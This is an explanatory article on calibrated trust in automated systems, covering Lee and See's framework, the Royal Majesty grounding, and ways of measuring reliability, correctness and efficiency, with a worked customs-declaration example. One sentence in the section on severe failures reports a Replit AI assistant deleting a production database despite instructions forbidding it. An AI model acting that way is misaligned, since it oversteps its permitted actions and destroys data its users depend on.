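# Calibrated trust in human-machine teaming: how much people should trust an automated system, and how much they do

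## What calibrated trust is and where the idea came from

Calibrated trust is trust in an automated system that matches what the system can do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, largely by watching operators run simulated industrial plants. It has since spread to cars, robots, military systems and generative AI. People miss a machine's mistakes when they trust it more than it deserves, and lose its help when they trust it too little.

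*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose vocabulary much later work has adopted, opens with failures of both kinds, including the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. Less than an hour later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading, speed and elapsed time. The autopilot could not detect the switch and stopped correcting for wind and current. The next evening the ship, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

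The National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the last watches before the grounding. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not make it out against the setting sun, but assumed it was the buoy. Later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights off the port side. The second officer acknowledged both reports but took no action. The master came up to check, but he looked at fixes his officers had plotted from the GPS and a radar overlay that showed the ship within 200 metres of its track. The bridge also had Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, but the second officer testified that he did not normally check the GPS against it.

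In its statement of the probable cause, the Board listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated features first, then poor training, flaws in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues, so trust was only one of several factors. Lee and See give the length of the drift as 24 hours, but more than 33 hours passed between the cable coming loose and the grounding.

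Lee and See take their opposite example from paper mills. In a 1988 field study, Zuboff found operators there who rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefit. One worker Zuboff interviewed had always judged a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable away from those cues. Lee and See don't estimate how much the mills lost, which would be hard to measure because an unused controller leaves no accident to investigate.

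### Trust, reliance, compliance and trustworthiness

Both cases describe what people did with a machine, whereas trust is a state of mind. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because someone who can verify every result without effort doesn't need trust, and neither does someone with nothing to lose.

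Reliance is the behaviour of depending on a system, for example by leaving an autopilot in control or using a program's output. Compliance is acting on a system's advice or alarm. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of a system that justify trusting it.

In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Theirs was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote. Some researchers go further and define trust as the risky act itself. Lee and See treat it as an attitude because they follow Ajzen and Fishbein's model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload and lack of time affect the steps that come after trust. If trust meant the behaviour, an operator who was too busy to switch a controller on would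 count as distrusting it.

A person can trust an automated system without relying on it, or the reverse. Suppose a dairy operator can run a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. She trusts the controller, but a blockage needs a response within seconds and setting up the controller takes a minute, so she works the pump herself. A month later, she no longer trusts the controller because it has twice failed to keep the flow steady. But two other valves need her attention, so she leaves the pump on automatic and keeps glancing at it. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) likewise found that operators of a simulated plant monitored automation more often when they distrusted it.

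A researcher who recorded only the switch's position would misjudge this operator's attitude both times. Yet the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that many studies that focus on system performance define or measure trust through reliance or compliance. The report describes this approach as too narrow for studying how trust develops over repeated interactions.

Reliance also has a narrower technical sense, which Meyer introduced in 2001 in work on warning systems. In that work, compliance means acting when a warning sounds, and reliance means taking no action while the system indicates that all is well. The officers of the Royal Majesty relied on their system in this sense too. Their autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoned position and would have sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Because the GPS was also dead-reckoning,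 the positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. From here on, reliance means any dependence on the system, with or without an alarm.

### From Muir to Lee and See

Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. Lee and See credit the notion to two papers, one by Muir in 1987 and one by Lee and Moray in 1994. Muir's paper developed Sheridan's 1975 argument that trust might govern how people use machines, much as it governs how they deal with each other.

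Much of the early evidence came from one laboratory task, a simulated pasteurisation plant in which the operator could run each part manually or leave it to an automatic controller. Lee reported four experiments with it in a 1992 dissertation under Moray. In the first, faults lowered operators' trust gradually over several trials. In the second, operators rated their trust and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model using those ratings and a term for each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators then used the automatic controllers. The third experiment, with different faults, gave a similar result.

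Those are high figures for a psychological model, though the bias term means that trust alone does not account for them. The role of self-confidence is probably the more useful finding. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to take manual control, while those who doubted their own ability tended to use the automatic controller. Two people with the same amount of trust can therefore behave differently. A fault in one controller also did not lower trust in other, similar controllers that worked independently of it, which suggests that people were judging particular machines and not automation in general.

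In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They traced disuse mainly to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the alarmed condition is. If a detector catches 99% of real faults and sounds wrongly on 1% of normal checks, and one check in a thousand involves a real fault, it produces about ten false alarms for every true one. Operators who learn to ignore it are responding to the fact that most of its alarms are false. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with it, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

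Lee and See draw a diagram with a person's trust on the vertical axis and the automation's capability, which they also label its trustworthiness, on the horizontal axis. Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where it matches capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, where trust exceeds capability and can lead to misuse. Points below it represent trust that falls short of capability, which can lead to disuse. Lee and See also ask how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability (resolution) and how closely it is tied to a particular function or moment (specificity).

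They call the region below the line "distrust". More recent papers, including *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, use the terms "under-trust" and "over-trust". "Under-trust" is the safer term because the National Academies cite evidence that distrust is related to trust but is a separate attitude, not simply the low end of the same scale.

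The diagram shows that more trust is not always better, and Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. However, the diagram does not cover abuse, because an operator's trust can fall exactly on the diagonal even when a manager has automated the wrong thing.

### Performance, process and purpose

To match their trust to what an automated system can do, people need information about the system. Lee and See sort this information into three bases of trust, building on earlier work by Lee and Moray.

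Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. The three correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman give as the grounds for trusting another person. The match is weakest for purpose, because a machine's purpose comes from its designers and the machine itself has no intentions or loyalties.

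The Royal Majesty case shows why performance alone is a poor basis for trust. Shortly after departure, the navigator compared the GPS and Loran-C positions and found them within about a mile of each other. The officers on watch described the first 24 hours as uneventful, so the system appeared to be working. If they had understood its process, they would have known that the receiver could fall back on dead reckoning without the autopilot detecting the change. The receiver's purpose was also a reason for caution, because its makers had designed it as a stand-alone instrument and on this ship it was feeding an autopilot.

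According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. People also infer one basis from another, taking good results as a sign that the method is sound or expecting good results because of a stated purpose. Designers can help by showing past performance, revealing intermediate results and explaining the intended range of use. They can also simplify the algorithm, though this may make the system less capable. The most capable system may be the hardest to understand, and Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable one could sometimes give better results overall because people would trust it appropriately.

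Researchers have disagreed about whether the bases come in a fixed order. Muir expected trust in machines to develop as it does between people in close relationships, from predictability through dependability to faith. In experiments published in 1996, however, Muir and Moray found that faith was most important at the start. Lee and See argue that the order depends on what information people have. For example, a new operator who has read a description of the machine but never run it can judge it only by its purpose. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates and did not find faith to be the best predictor of overall trust, which makes Lee and See's explanation more plausible.

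### How trust and reliance feed each other

Trust changes as people work with a machine. An operator's trust influences whether they rely on the automation. Reliance affects how well the operator and machine perform together and how much the operator sees of the machine's behavior. What the operator sees then raises or lowers their trust, which influences whether they rely on the automation later.

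The cycle can keep a person making either kind of error. Lee and See point out that people tend not to use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. This is worst for automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because operators can watch it work only while it is switched on. That may be one reason trust did not fully recover in the pasteurisation experiments after reliability improved. People who trust a system highly may monitor it less, so they can miss occasional faults and their trust can keep growing. Two operators who start with slightly different attitudes can therefore diverge until one runs everything on automatic and the other runs everything by hand.

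Trust also takes time to move. Lee and Moray's analysis of the pasteurisation data suggested that a first-order differential equation describes the change. In its simplest form such an equation is

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

where T is the person's present trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the automation kept performing as it does now, and τ (tau) is a time constant. When a fault lowers T*, trust falls towards the new level, quickly at first and then more slowly, covering about 63% of the gap in a time τ. If τ is large, the operator goes on trusting a controller that has already failed, and later goes on distrusting it after an engineer has repaired it. Trust can be badly calibrated during both periods even if it is right on average.

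Trust changes less smoothly than the equation predicts. In Muir and Moray's work, trust tended to reflect the automation's worst behaviour. Small faults with unpredictable effects also reduced trust more than large constant errors, presumably because operators can learn to work around a constant error.

### What makes a person and a machine a team

Most early research concerned a user and a tool. The designer assigned certain functions to the machine, and the operator decided when to switch them on. The National Academies use "team" for a looser arrangement in which members have a high degree of autonomy and none has complete control over the others, so coordination has to emerge from their interaction. Members may need to negotiate goals and sometimes give up an individual goal for a joint one. It helps if they can direct one another as well as observe one another.

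The US military has taken up the idea with some enthusiasm. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) describe its plans to use intelligent machines as partners to human operators, not only as tools. One example is the Air Force's Skyborg programme, in which autonomous drones would carry sensors ahead of crewed fighter jets, so that commanders could take risks with the drones that they would not take with pilots. Konaev et al. judged that intelligent systems were still largely tools at the time.

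Trusting a pump controller means expecting it to do its job, but trust in an AI teammate also depends on whether it seems to share the person's goals. The National Academies committee doubts that members of a human-AI team can always assume a shared goal, particularly in fast-moving military operations. An AI system may act on more information than the person has, and the person may distrust it because its goals seem to have diverged, even though it is performing well.

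People also seem to treat a machine partner differently from a human one. In a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe, participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' beliefs about how others saw them affected their delegation to the supposed human, but not to the automation. This is probably because people expect to share responsibility with a human partner but feel solely responsible when the partner is a machine.

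One objection to the word "team" is that people who hear a machine called a teammate may expect from it what they expect from a colleague, including loyalty and a share of the responsibility, and trust it more than its performance warrants. Konaev and colleagues write of the need to learn how soldiers could come to trust AI partners as they now trust fellow soldiers, which is close to treating a machine as a colleague in this way. Lee and See give the objection some support. They warn that a computer designed as a conversational partner may lead people to attribute human characteristics to it and form false expectations, and they advise designers to evaluate any such humanising carefully. But their evidence is about voices, images and screen layouts, and they write of human-automation "partnerships" themselves. The idea that the word alone raises trust is still a guess. If it does, that could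 help in some settings, since Lee and See also cite research in which people were more likely to reject an automated aid than a human one.

Trust within human teams can be badly calibrated too. The master of the Royal Majesty asked three times about the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes. When the chief officer finally reported that the ship had passed it, the master asked whether the officer had detected the buoy on radar, but not whether anyone had seen it.

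## Deciding how much trust a system deserves: reliability, correctness and efficiency

Judging whether a person trusts a system too much or too little requires an estimate of how much trust the system deserves. That estimate depends mostly on the system's reliability, correctness and efficiency. Reliability is how consistently the system performs over time and across the conditions of use. Correctness is whether an output or action is right for the task. Efficiency is how much using the system saves over working without it, after subtracting the time people spend checking and repairing its work.

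This grouping is for convenience, as there is no standard one. In April 2024, Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* stated that there were still no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems. The university's Software Engineering Institute and the US Department of Defense had launched a centre in 2023 to develop methods.

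Reliability, correctness and efficiency mostly cover what Lee and See call performance. They leave out process and purpose, which matter most when a system has a short track record or when its maker and user want different things.

### Reliability, condition by condition

Suppose a clerk who prepares customs declarations can have an AI system draft them, and the system gets 80% of them right. If three quarters of the declarations are for routine goods, and the system gets 99% of those right, it gets only 23% of the others right, so no single level of trust suits both kinds.

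*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. To meet that standard, the clerk's firm would first decide what counts as a failure, such as a wrong tariff code. It would then list the conditions likely to matter, such as type of goods, country of origin and invoice layout. Finally, it would test a sample of declarations from each condition and keep the results separate.

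The firm also has to record how often people used the system so that it can calculate a failure rate. Forty wrong declarations would be a terrible record out of 100 and a good one out of 100,000. The results hold only for the configuration the firm tested. If the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, Pan and colleagues say the firm should retest whatever the change affects.

Testing the model alone isn't enough. For example, a maintenance assistant could retrieve a superseded procedure, which a language model presents as current and a technician accepts. The technician then does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed.

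Two systems with the same average success rate can also differ in how consistently they perform when someone repeats a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. Suppose two systems both succeed on 80% of attempts. One always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, so it scores 1. The other has an 80% chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.36. A user can learn which two tasks the first system fails, but the second system's failures have no such pattern to learn. A benchmark that runs each task only once can't distinguish the two systems, because p is then always 0 or 1 and both score 1.

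Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing a system's success rate under some disturbance by its normal success rate, capped at 1. The disturbances include tool failures, reordered data fields and reworded requests. A customs system whose success rate fell from 80% to 60% when invoices arrived in a new layout would score 0.75. One that was right 10% of the time in either layout would score 1, so robustness means little without a measure of correctness.

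In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, and the overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, which won't suit every use. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a more accurate new version is also more reliable.

### Correctness, with an independent check

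To estimate a system's correctness, evaluators compare a sample of its outputs with the right answers, task by task. They first have to define what counts as a right answer. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures even when the final output is correct, and they count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and refers the case to a person.

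They treat bad reasoning more strictly than most users need for the immediate task, since goods with a correct tariff code clear customs however the system chose the code. But the same reasoning may produce a wrong code next time, so it makes sense to keep a separate record of correct answers reached through bad reasoning.

A check on a system must not share the system's sources of error, as the autopilot's check did on the Royal Majesty. A similar problem can arise when one AI model reviews another. Two models that each err on 20% of tasks will both be wrong on only 4% if their errors are independent, but on 20% if they err on the same tasks, in which case the reviewer will catch none of the errors. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together.

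Reading an output for plausibility is also a weak check. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to nonexistent works and a fabricated court quotation. A careful reader could easily have missed both, but looking up each source would have exposed them. For customs declarations, the safest method is probably to have a second clerk classify the goods without seeing the system's answer. The firm can estimate how well its everyday check works by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the clerks find.

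Average accuracy is only a starting point for deciding how much to trust a system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that sorts cases into two classes with 50% accuracy, which looks no better than flipping a coin. If an explanation reveals that the model is right more often about some kinds of case than others, a user can trust it on the cases where it does better, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. For Jacovi and colleagues, trusting a model to be correct therefore means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

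A system's stated confidence can help with this if it is accurate. Rabanser and colleagues check whether a system succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it gives 80% confidence. They also check whether its confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The customs system could pass the first test by giving every draft 80% confidence, but the clerk would still not know which drafts to examine.

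### Efficiency, against the person working alone

A correct output is of little use if getting it takes longer than doing the work without the system. To measure efficiency, the firm could randomly assign similar declarations to clerks with and without the system. It would have to time each declaration through its last correction, even if that comes weeks later. Software teams that use AI-written code also have to count the time spent correcting it.

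Evaluations often omit this comparison. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* that many general measures of performance are based on the assumption that a result will carry over to the user's own task and help with it.

A user's impression is a poor guide to how much trust a system deserves, because the savings are frequent and small while the losses are rare and large. Suppose a system takes 5 minutes to produce a declaration that would take an hour by hand, and gets one in five wrong. A clerk who never checks its work will save 55 minutes on four declarations out of five, and will probably find the system very helpful. But if each mistake takes ten hours to sort out, the clerk would have saved time by doing the declarations by hand.

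### When to check, when to skip the check and when to work by hand

The three estimates combine into a rule for how far to rely on a system. The numbers in this example are invented. The clerk takes 60 minutes to complete a declaration by hand and, for simplicity, makes no errors. With the system it takes 5 minutes. Checking the draft takes another 15 minutes and catches 90% of errors. An error adds 40 minutes for repair if the clerk catches it, and 600 minutes if the clerk misses it.

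Let p be the probability that a draft is correct. The expected cost in minutes is then:

- without a check: 5 + 600(1 − p)
- with a check: 5 + 15 + (1 − p)(0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 600) = 20 + 96(1 − p)
- by hand: 60

At 80% correctness, the time comes to 125 minutes if the clerk uses the system's drafts unchecked, 39.2 minutes if the clerk checks them, and 60 minutes if the clerk does the work by hand. The clerk should therefore use the system and check every draft. Using the drafts without checking them would be worse than not using the system at all.

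Comparing the options in pairs gives two thresholds. Using the system and checking its output is better than working manually when 20 + 96(1 − p) is less than 60, which requires p to be above 58.3%. Skipping the check is better still when 5 + 600(1 − p) is less than 20 + 96(1 − p), which requires p to be above 97.0%. The clerk should therefore keep checking as p rises from 60% to 95%, even though the system becomes much more useful, but should stop checking if p rises from 96% to 98%.

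The thresholds for trusting a system depend on the stakes. An error might take only a phone call to customs to fix, or it might delay a shipment of fresh food until it spoils.

| Cost of a missed error (minutes) | Checked use beats manual work above | Skipping the check pays above | Best choice at 80% correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.8% | 16.7% | Use without checking (17 minutes) |
| 600 | 58.3% | 97.0% | Use and check (39.2 minutes) |
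| 6,000 | 93.7% | 99.7% | Work by hand (60 minutes) |

Accuracy alone is not enough to determine how much trust is appropriate. A system with 80% accuracy deserves to be used freely, used with care or not used at all, depending on how serious the consequences of a mistake are.

The quality of the check matters almost as much. If the clerk catches only half of the errors, checked use at 80% takes an average of 84 minutes when each missed error adds 600, and working by hand becomes the better choice. The result also depends on how accurate clerks are when working alone. If they make a 600-minute error in 5% of declarations, manual work averages 90 minutes once those errors are counted, and a system with a good check is worth using above 27.1%. People who compare a machine with a perfect human will tend to undertrust the machine.

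Knowing where the system does well can also save time. With the mix of goods described earlier, the clerk could skip the check on routine declarations, at 11 minutes each, and do the unusual ones by hand. The average time would fall from 39.2 minutes to 23.3 without any improvement in the system.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, applies statistical decision theory to studies in which an AI system advises a person who makes the final decision. The benchmark is the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. The framework separates what people lose by following the advice too often or too seldom from what they lose by failing to distinguish the situations they face. The clerk who checks every draft has chosen the best uniform policy, but loses about 16 minutes per declaration by not distinguishing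 routine goods from unusual ones.

All of this assumes that someone knows which answer is correct and how much harm a mistake would do. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers now apply trust calibration to many decisions where nobody knows these things. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a thunderstorm approaching, who asks an AI tool for advice. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. That is true, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. It hardly matters whether the tool deserved trust about distances, because the hiker needed to consider whether distance was the right thing to ask about, or whether to wait or turn back.

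Benk and Sokol add that an AI system may change what its user wants, and so change the standard for judging its advice. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Customs declarations are fairly close to that. The clerk's firm can manage uncertainty about costs by trying several values, as in the table, and seeing whether the best choice changes. Uncertainty about goals is harder to handle. No threshold will help someone who asks an AI system whether to change careers, at least until they have decided what a good outcome would be.

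### How little a short clean record proves

The rule needs a value for p, which people usually estimate from a limited number of trials. How precise the estimate must be depends on the thresholds. If 80 out of 100 test declarations are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. That whole interval lies between 58.3% and 97.0%, so the clerk should check the drafts wherever in it the true figure falls. If 8 out of 10 are correct, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%. This extends below 58.3%, so the firm can't yet tell whether the system is worth using.

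A record with no failures is easier to misread. Suppose the firm tries 300 declarations and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is f and failures are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. A system that fails 1% of the time would produce it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which is slightly less than 5%. The 300 trials therefore show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

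If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A new user may form an opinion after seeing only twenty good answers in a row, which are compatible with a failure rate of 14%. In the customs example, skipping the check requires an error rate below 2.98%, which about 100 clean trials would support. If a missed error loses the firm 6,000 minutes, the error rate has to be below 0.28%, and the firm would need roughly 1,070 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

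These figures are favourable because they assume that the trials are independent. Pan and colleagues note that failures in field records often depend on each other. Suppose the 300 trials were 30 declarations in ten wordings each, and the system got either all ten wordings of a declaration right or all ten wrong. The evidence would then amount to only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be about 10%.

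The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Konaev and colleagues note that an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its system had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations but was poor at handling people who behaved unexpectedly, for example by walking alongside a bicycle. Testing it on more ordinary simulated pedestrians would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing the problem. Engineers can look for rare failures more efficiently by testing under deliberately difficult conditions, such as corrupted inputs, but the failure rate in those tests will differ from the one users experience.

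Testing of this kind can't provide enough evidence about the most serious failures. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that through flying alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore have to rely partly on knowledge of how the system works and how its parts can fail, which Lee and See call "process". The US nuclear regulator, for instance, models thousands of potential failure modes in reactors.

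Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations. They keep this result out of their overall score, unlike the other parts of reliability, because good behaviour on 99% of tasks could otherwise hide a catastrophe on the remaining 1%. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

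### Warranted trust

People do not always base their trust on evidence like this. A clerk might trust the customs system because its interface looks professional. If the system happens to be very good, the clerk's trust will be calibrated but still flawed, because the clerk would have trusted a bad system with the same interface just as much.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They define trustworthiness relative to a "contract", a particular thing the user expects the system to do, such as give correct answers or protect private data. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and a person's trust is warranted if changing that ability would change the trust. Similarly, distrust is warranted if it results from the system's inability to keep the contract.

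They also use an interface as an example. Well-funded projects tend to produce both better interfaces and better models, so the two are often found together even though neither causes the other. They cite a case in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

Jacovi and colleagues write that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust, but the two ideas are better kept apart. Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's trustworthiness, and warrant is the reason they match. The difference matters once the system changes. Suppose the customs system is 98% correct and the clerk, impressed by the interface, skips the check. That is the right choice, and declarations take an average of 17 minutes each. Then an update lowers correctness to 85%. The interface looks the same, so the clerk still skips the check.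 The average rises to 95 minutes, when checking would have kept it to about 34. A clerk whose trust came from regular spot checks would have had a chance to notice the drop in correctness.

Trust in a system can be warranted in two ways. "Intrinsic" trust comes from understanding how the system reasons and finding that its reasoning matches the user's idea of good reasoning. A layperson may be able to read a small decision tree, but can't judge its reasoning without some idea of how an expert would approach the problem. "Extrinsic" trust comes from the system's behaviour, which people can learn about from experts, its record in use or test results. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as trust in the evaluation, since it is warranted only if the cases in the evaluation resemble those the user will face.

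One proposed test of whether trust is warranted is to measure it, change the system's real quality, and measure it again. An experimenter could secretly degrade the system's predictions or replace them with perfect ones. Under this proposal, the more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The test works well for detecting trust that is based on nothing relevant, because such trust will not change. It is less good at showing how much trust should change. Someone who abandons a system after its correctness falls from 99% to 98% has responded strongly to a real change, but has probably overreacted. The test also needs to run long enough for people to notice the difference. At those rates, most users would have to examine dozens of outputs before finding a single error.

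### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

Most users can't run such tests themselves, so they depend on what others tell them about a system. Steinmetz and colleagues, most of them at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, designed the Trust Calibration Maturity Model to convey that information compactly. An expert who knows the system scores it for a particular user and task on five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability.

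Each dimension has four levels. At level 1, nobody has addressed the matter in a way that helps users. Level 2 requires basic steps, level 3 a systematic analysis, and level 4 a comprehensive one that also considers the person and the system working together. For performance, level 2 requires a known result on a task similar to the user's. Level 3 requires systematic evaluation on the task itself, with at least one estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 adds, among other things, a measurement of how well users do their own work with the system. A system must meet every criterion for a level to receive that level.

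Steinmetz and colleagues scored two systems. One was ChatGPT with GPT-4, answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who assesses compliance with nonproliferation agreements. The other was a set of PhaseNet models, which find seismic wave arrivals in sensor data, applied to earthquakes in Italy.

| Dimension | ChatGPT with GPT-4 | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2 | 3 |
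| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | 3 | 1 |

GPT-4 did well on a public science benchmark, but the benchmark didn't cover nuclear science. Apart from one set of 100 questions, there was almost no public material for testing it on that subject. Even a perfect result on those 100 questions would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 3%. PhaseNet scored higher than GPT-4 on performance because its developers had measured it on the relevant data and estimated the uncertainty.

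The scores rate how well people know a system's performance, not how good that performance is. PhaseNet, for example, scores 3 and has a recall of 0.80 ± 0.05, so it misses about one wave arrival in five. Even a useless system could reach level 4 if its performance were thoroughly and reliably documented. For this reason, Steinmetz and colleagues intend the scores to accompany performance figures. A user who sees "level 4" alone might well take it as a recommendation.

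When used properly, the model complements the decision rule well, because it shows how much confidence to place in the number that goes into the rule. A claimed correctness of 98% would justify skipping the check in the customs example, but a firm that knew the figure came from a level 2 evaluation would be wise to keep checking until it had run its own tests. The model is weaker on efficiency, which usability covers only in part. The criteria don't require anyone to measure the user's own results until level 4, which Steinmetz and colleagues describe as aspirational for most systems. They also concede that the criteria are somewhat subjective. They offer the two scorings as illustrations and report no experiment showing that people who see the scores trust systems more appropriately.

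### Whether the maker's interests matter

The five dimensions include performance and, under transparency, much of what Lee and See mean by process. Neither they nor reliability, correctness and efficiency include the system's intended purpose. An obvious objection to leaving out purpose is that a competent system can still serve someone other than the person using it.

The objection dates back at least to 1983, when the sociologist Bernard Barber, whom Lee and See quote, distinguished the expectation that others will perform competently from the expectation that they will put our interests above their own. Studies of online shopping make a similar distinction. In one model, described in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), customers judge a vendor's competence, benevolence and integrity. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust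 that an assistant has the skills it needs ("competence trust") from trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives ("alignment trust").

One reason to apply this to AI assistants is that their developers can advance their own interests at users' expense. They can do so because, as *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out, developers keep control of an assistant's behaviour, its memory and the settings that affect how much people engage with it, while users come to depend on it.

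One reply is that a maker's motives matter only through their effects, which good tests will detect. This is largely right. Suppose the customs system also recommends freight agents, and its maker earns a commission from one of them. If the firm compares each recommendation with the best agent available for that shipment, any bias will show up as a lower rate of correct recommendations, so the firm doesn't need to know what the maker intended.

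But the firm will make that comparison only if it thinks to count a bad recommendation as a failure, and knowing about the commission would prompt it to do so. The maker's motives also affect which recommendations are wrong. If 2% are wrong at random, and each error adds 600 minutes, the firm should skip the check. A maker who wanted to earn the most from commissions would steer clients on the most valuable shipments. If the wrong 2% add 6,000 minutes each, using the system takes an average of 125 minutes per declaration without the check and about 33 with it, even though the system is correct just as often as when its errors are random.

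A maker can also revise the system after testing, and its interests give some indication of how it will do so. Using the system may also cause harm outside the task. Steinmetz and colleagues observe that the nonproliferation analyst's questions go to OpenAI, which is a security weakness if the analyst does not consider the company a trusted party. This would be true even if all the answers were correct.

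So a system's purpose does affect how much trust is appropriate, mainly by affecting what to test for and how far to rely on old results. It can't replace the tests, because a well-meaning maker can still build a system that gets tariff codes wrong. A conflict of interest over freight agents also isn't a reason to distrust the system's arithmetic. The clerk can trust one function and be wary of another, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

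*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) treats technical quality as the foundation of trust but adds accountability, which includes a clear and enforceable assignment of responsibility. Accountability affects the decision rule by changing how much of the loss from a missed error the user bears. If the maker of the customs system agreed to compensate the clerk's firm for half of that loss, the firm would lose 300 minutes per missed error instead of 600, and it could skip the check above 93.6% correctness instead of 97.0%. Each error would do as much harm as before, but the company best placed to prevent it would bear half of the loss.

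## Measuring how much people trust a system

The customs firm can test its system to work out how much a clerk should rely on it, but it also needs to know how much the clerk does trust it. Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. They either ask people about it or infer it from something they can record, such as whether people accept advice or where they look. Every method also measures things other than trust, and two methods often give different results for the same person.

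### The main questionnaires

Muir's questionnaire came from the pasteurisation experiments. Operators rate how well a controller does its job (competence), how easily they can tell what it will do next (predictability) and how far they can count on it (dependability). They also rate their faith that it will cope with situations they haven't yet seen. Researchers use a separate rating of overall trust to see which component correlates with it most strongly. Operators may not fully separate the components, because someone who has watched a controller hold the flow steady for an hour has the same evidence for its competence, predictability and dependability.

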